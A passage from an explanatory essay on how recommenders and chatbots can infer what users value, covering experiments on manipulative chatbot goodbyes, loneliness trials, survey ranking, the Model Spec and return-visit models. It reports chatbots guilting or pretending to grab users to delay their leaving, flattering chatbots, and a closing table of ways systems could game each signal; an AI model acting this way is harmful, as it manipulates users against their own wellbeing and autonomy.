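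The most effective reply, "one more thing", seems to carry little risk of driving annoyed users away. In a final experiment, people read a goodbye exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The rating was 43 out of 100 after "one more thing" and 46 after a neutral farewell, compared with 70 after the chatbot said that it existed only for the user and 74 after it pretended to grab the user's arm.

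The test of the apps cannot show that companies designed these replies, which could also come from training on engagement or from chatbots playing dramatic characters, as some of the tested ones did. The experiments involved one conversation, prolonged by a minute or so, and nobody has shown that the same replies keep someone talking when they get them every night.

### Trials that find benefits

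The sixth app, a well-being coach called Flourish, never tried to delay the user. Its chatbot asks about the user's mood and suggests activities, many involving other people, such as complimenting someone. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested it on 486 students at three American colleges. A random half had the app for six weeks, while the rest were on a waiting list.

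Students with the app reported more positive feelings by the end (a difference of 0.33 standard deviations), a stronger sense of belonging and a larger drop in loneliness. Their depression, anxiety and stress did not change measurably. They used the app on 3.5 days a week on average, although the researchers had asked for only two, so coming back to a chatbot need not be a bad sign.

A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because students who get something new may feel better just from the attention. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish. A third, Julian De Freitas, who also led the study of goodbyes, advises the company and owns shares in it.

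Results on loneliness are mixed. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. But beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes an experiment by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues in which a human stranger helped more than a chatbot designed to be highly supportive.

Surveys that follow users for a year have linked chatbots with loneliness and lower well-being, but they leave the cause uncertain. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who were still heavily engaged with chatbots reported lower well-being and less time with other people. Heavy use might have left less time for friends, or people with fewer friends might have kept using the app. Another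 year-long study, reported in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), suggests that both happen.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 625 ChatGPT users were paid to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Few were looking for companionship, and 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Those who stopped for 14 days became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among those who still answered. The effect was small, as with leaving Facebook or Instagram, but in this trial neither mood nor general well-being improved.

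More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), which could bias the comparison, although adjusting for this gave similar results. All participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study probably missed people who depend on it heavily.

Some participants said they had asked family for recipes or talked ideas through with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. Someone who wants a recipe from ChatGPT may be right that it will give her a good one faster than her mother would. Her desire is good evidence about the recipe, but weak evidence about what she loses by not phoning her mother.

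## Ratings, reflection and return visits as alternative evidence

A company that doesn't want its system to learn from behaviour in the moment needs another signal. It can ask people how they feel while they use the system, how they feel about it the next day, or what they want when they have time to think. It can also wait to see whether they come back. Each of these signals has its own errors.

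### Ratings during and after use

If an app asked the woman every few minutes how much she was enjoying her scrolling, her answers would measure experienced utility. Unlike watch time, they could be used to identify clips that hold her attention without pleasing her. But she can only rate what she has felt so far, so she may give a midnight clip a 7 and then lose an hour's sleep because of it. The people who talked to a flattering chatbot for three weeks enjoyed the conversations, and their ratings didn't show that they were becoming less satisfied with their friends and family.

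If the app asks her the next morning, she can take the lost sleep into account. But her answer then measures remembered utility, which is biased towards the most intense moment and the end of the experience (the peak–end effect).

Suppose the woman watches 12 clips on each of two evenings. On Monday she would rate every clip a 5. On Tuesday she would rate ten clips a 2, one a 9 and the last a 7. Tuesday's clips average only 3, but the peak and the end average 8, so she will probably remember Tuesday as the better evening. A recommender trained on her morning ratings would learn to serve one spectacular clip among many dull ones, and to save a good one for when she is about to stop. Her ratings would also barely reflect how long she watched, which is a serious gap if the main harm of scrolling is the time it takes.

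### Surveys that platforms use for ranking

YouTube already uses ratings of this kind. In a 2021 blog post, its vice-president of engineering, Cristos Goodrow, said the company asks some viewers to rate videos they have watched on a scale of one to five stars. It counts the time spent watching a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five stars. Most viewers don't fill in a survey for most videos, so YouTube trained a model to predict the ratings they would have given. The recommender uses these predictions alongside clicks, watch time, shares and likes.

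Predicted survey answers are weaker evidence than real ones. People who fill in surveys may differ from those who ignore them, and a model that predicts ratings partly from behaviour can bring back some of the errors the survey was meant to remove.

In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), Tom Cunningham and colleagues collected public evidence from several platforms. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform. Adding measures of quality and survey answers about individual items can keep even more of them, so a company doesn't necessarily lose users by asking what they value.

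It is less clear that users end up better off. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. That is unsurprising, since even leaving Facebook for weeks improved people's emotional state only slightly, and reordering posts is a much smaller change.

### Reports from people who have already tried it

Someone who wants to know how much she will enjoy something can ask a person who has just done it. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) tested how well this works with undergraduates about to go on a five-minute speed date. According to Time, each woman received either a photograph and short profile of the man, with details such as his height, home town and favourite film, or a rating from 1 to 100 by another woman who had been on a speed date with him. Each participant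 then predicted how much she would enjoy her date.

The women predicted their own enjoyment more accurately from the other woman's rating than from the profile. Only 25 women made these predictions, but a second experiment found a similar result with 88 students, who predicted how they would react to a peer's evaluation. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports a gain in accuracy of 30 to 60%.

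Whether a stranger's report predicts your enjoyment better than your own forecast depends on how much tastes differ. Suppose women's enjoyment of a date with the same man has a standard deviation of 10 points. One woman's rating will then typically miss another's by about $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} \approx 14$ points. If the second woman's own forecast typically misses by 20, the rating is more accurate. The average of ten women's ratings would miss by about 10.5, and adding more ratings could not bring the error below 10, because her enjoyment typically differs from the average by that much. If the standard deviation were 30, a single rating would miss by about 42 points, and her own forecast would be more accurate.

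In the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert makes the stronger claim that another person's enjoyment is a better guide than "knowing anything about the experience itself". The experiments don't fully support this, because the women had only a photograph and a few facts to go on, while someone choosing a career or a city can find out far more. The students also got reports from other students, whose tastes were probably similar to theirs.

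Most people don't expect this method to work. Both the participants and independent judges thought that information about the event would lead to better predictions. A recommender could still apply the method on the woman's behalf by collecting other people's reports, as sites with star ratings already do. But people mostly rate things they chose because they expected to like them, and sellers can pay for praise. Timing also matters, because someone who has just put her phone down after an hour of scrolling can describe the hour better than someone who remembers last week's best clip.

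### Considered preferences and instructions

People can also tell a system what they want when they aren't using it. The participants in *Digital Addiction* did this by setting time limits for the following day, and Milli and colleagues built a Twitter feed from the tweets users said they wanted. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes a way for users to steer a recommender with requests in ordinary language, so the woman could ask for less politics and more gardening.

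A request like this is partly a forecast. She may ask for documentaries at breakfast because she expects to enjoy them, then find them dull at ten at night, when she is tired. The people who planned a different snack for each Monday made a similar mistake. If the system followed her request strictly, it would give her a feed she had chosen carefully but didn't like.

Chatbot developers have to decide how far to treat requests as evidence of what users value. OpenAI addressed this in October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its GPT models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. A passage of the Spec quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises models that follow instructions only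 literally or aim for immediate approval. It also rejects models that "privately decide[] what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, GPT can point out that he may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of his regret as his decision.

Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that under OpenAI's Model Spec, preferences inferred from context must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. GPT should also not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. Users can ask for a one-sided answer, but GPT should not give one merely because it thinks they would like to hear it (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

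日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) describes an example in the Spec that is close to the problem of the woman and her phone. A user once asked GPT not to let him order sweets on impulse, and now he asks it to order a lava cake. Under the Spec, GPT should ask whether he means this as an exception or would like to wait a little before deciding, rather than order the cake straight away or flatly refuse.

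This respects both his earlier request and his present one, but he has to answer while he still wants the cake. If a cue caused the craving, his answer may be no better evidence than his order. GPT would learn more from his choice after a half-hour wait. The example is also easier than many real cases because he had stated his considered preference in advance. If he had never mentioned sweets and merely ordered them every night, GPT would have much less evidence of what he wanted on reflection. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

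### Inferring value from return visits

A platform can also look at when people come back, without asking them questions. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Meta, proposes a way to separate impulse from value in the record of a person's visits. The method assumes that a worthwhile session makes her more likely to return for a long time afterwards, while one that was only moreish, in Kleinberg and colleagues' sense, brings her back soon or not at all.

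In their model, each session adds something to the rate at which she opens the app. After a time $t$, the addition is

$$a_I\, b_I\, e^{-b_I t} + a_V\, b_V\, e^{-b_V t}.$$

Here $a_I$ is the average number of extra visits that the session's moreishness will eventually cause, and $a_V$ is the average number that its value will cause. These effects fade at rates $b_I$ and $b_V$, where $b_I$ is larger by assumption. Her total visit rate is a constant plus the additions from all her past sessions.

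Suppose $b_I = 4$ and $b_V = 1$, as in most of the researchers' simulations, with time in days. A moreish session has $a_I = 0.4$ and $a_V = 0.1$, and a valuable one has $a_I = 0.1$ and $a_V = 0.4$. The table shows how much each session adds to her visits per day.

| Time since the session | Moreish session | Valuable session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

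Each session directly causes half an extra visit on average, so a platform could not tell the sessions apart by the number of visits, but it could by their timing. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a platform with enough data of this kind can infer how much each type of content appeals to a person's impulses and how much she values it.

They tested the method only on synthetic data generated from the same model. The method recovered the simulated user's preferences, and recommendations based on her estimated values gave her the most value possible in the simulation. Ranking by a mixture of value and moreishness gave her only about half as much, even when the two were only slightly opposed. These results show that the calculation works if people behave as the model assumes, but they don't show whether real people behave that way.

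The method also needs a lot of data. One test simulated 1,024,000 visits by a single user. Someone who opened an app 20 times a day would take about 140 years to produce that many. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling the records of people who behave alike. Their proof assumes that what the platform shows a person doesn't depend on when she visited before, but real feeds often respond to past visits.

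A bigger problem is that craving could last. The researchers' own simulations show that the method cannot separate craving from value when both fade at the same rate. If craving fades more slowly, the result is worse. The method treats whatever fades slowly as value, so the platform would promote the clips that cause the most persistent cravings.

There is some reason to worry that people may keep returning against their own goals. Holton and Berridge think the desire to use the internet can long outlive the enjoyment that started it, and the effects of habit in *Digital Addiction* lasted for weeks. Agarwal and colleagues accept that this may happen and say they do not model long-term addiction. But they cite evidence that value and long-term use tend to go together, and they expect return visits to be a better guide to value than engagement on average.

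The method can also miss value that gives people no reason to return. If the woman fixes a dripping tap by following a clip, she may not open the app again for a week. A platform could check for cue-driven visits by switching off notifications for a random group of users. If they soon stopped coming back, their earlier returns were probably weak evidence that they valued the app.

### Recommenders that discourage overuse

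Another approach treats very long use as a warning sign. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, built a recommender from two modules that learn together. One gains a point when a user accepts a recommendation and loses a point when the user rejects it. The other gains a point when the user avoids content and loses a point for prolonged use.

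The test used simulated users who act partly from habit and partly by planning ahead. A short session could turn into a long one, with bad after-effects. When both modules tried to maximize engagement, users who found most content addictive usually ended up overusing social media. An early version with opposed modules reduced overuse, but many users eventually left altogether. When both modules learned from every interaction, more users settled into alternating between social media and healthier activities, though some overuse persisted under difficult conditions.

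Livella and colleagues decided in advance that long use was harmful, so their simulation cannot test whether it is. A real system that penalized long sessions would treat a film the woman loved the same way as two hours of clips she wanted to stop watching.

Breaks can also benefit the platform. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) uses a model in which good recommendations make people use a system more, but their interest declines with extended use. A well-timed break may therefore increase long-term use. But the goal is still long-term engagement, which does not favor suggesting a break that would help the user but make her less likely to return.

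Uğurel and Yabe go further and let a recommender suggest nothing. Their system, tested on simulated travellers, recommends an outing only if the benefit is likely enough to exceed the cost of getting there. Suppose it estimates that a restaurant across town is worth 6 to someone, with a standard deviation of 2, and that the journey costs 5. The chance that the trip is worth making is about 69%, so a system that required 80% would suggest nothing or somewhere closer. Another version of the rule compares the suggestion with the best option the person could have chosen alone. Both versions depend on a good estimate of the benefit, and an estimate based on where people went before will include any mistakes they made in choosing.

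### Comparing and combining the signals

Combining signals helps most when their errors are independent. In the earlier model of clips, the most wanted of 1,000 had an average value of 1.4 when pull had four times the variance of value. Suppose the platform also has a rating for each clip, whose errors have the same variance as value. Choosing by the rating alone would raise the average to 2.3. Using both signals, with the rating weighted four times as heavily as the want, would raise it to 2.4, so behaviour adds only a little once a platform has a good rating.

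Those figures are based on the assumption that nobody is trying to raise the ratings. A system trained on any signal may find ways to improve that signal without making people better off, as the table shows.

| Signal | Utility it measures | Known bias | How a system could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and watch time | Decision utility | Cues, habit and social pressure can increase them | Show clips that are hard to stop watching |
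| Ratings during use | Experienced utility | They miss later effects | Flatter or amuse people at the expense of sleep or friendships |
| Ratings afterwards | Remembered utility | The peak and the end count too much, and length too little | Surround one spectacular clip with filler and finish on a good one |
| Considered preferences and instructions | Mainly predicted utility | People mispredict what they will enjoy | Persuade people to ask for what is easy to supply |
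| Reports from other people | Someone else's experienced or remembered utility | Tastes differ, and the people who report may not be typical | Collect reports mainly from satisfied users |
| Return visits | Decision utility over a longer period | Cravings and habits can last, and some valuable things give no reason to return | Create habits that fade slowly |
| Long sessions, counted as harm | Decision utility, with prolonged use counted against the system | Some long sessions are worthwhile | Split one long session into many short ones |
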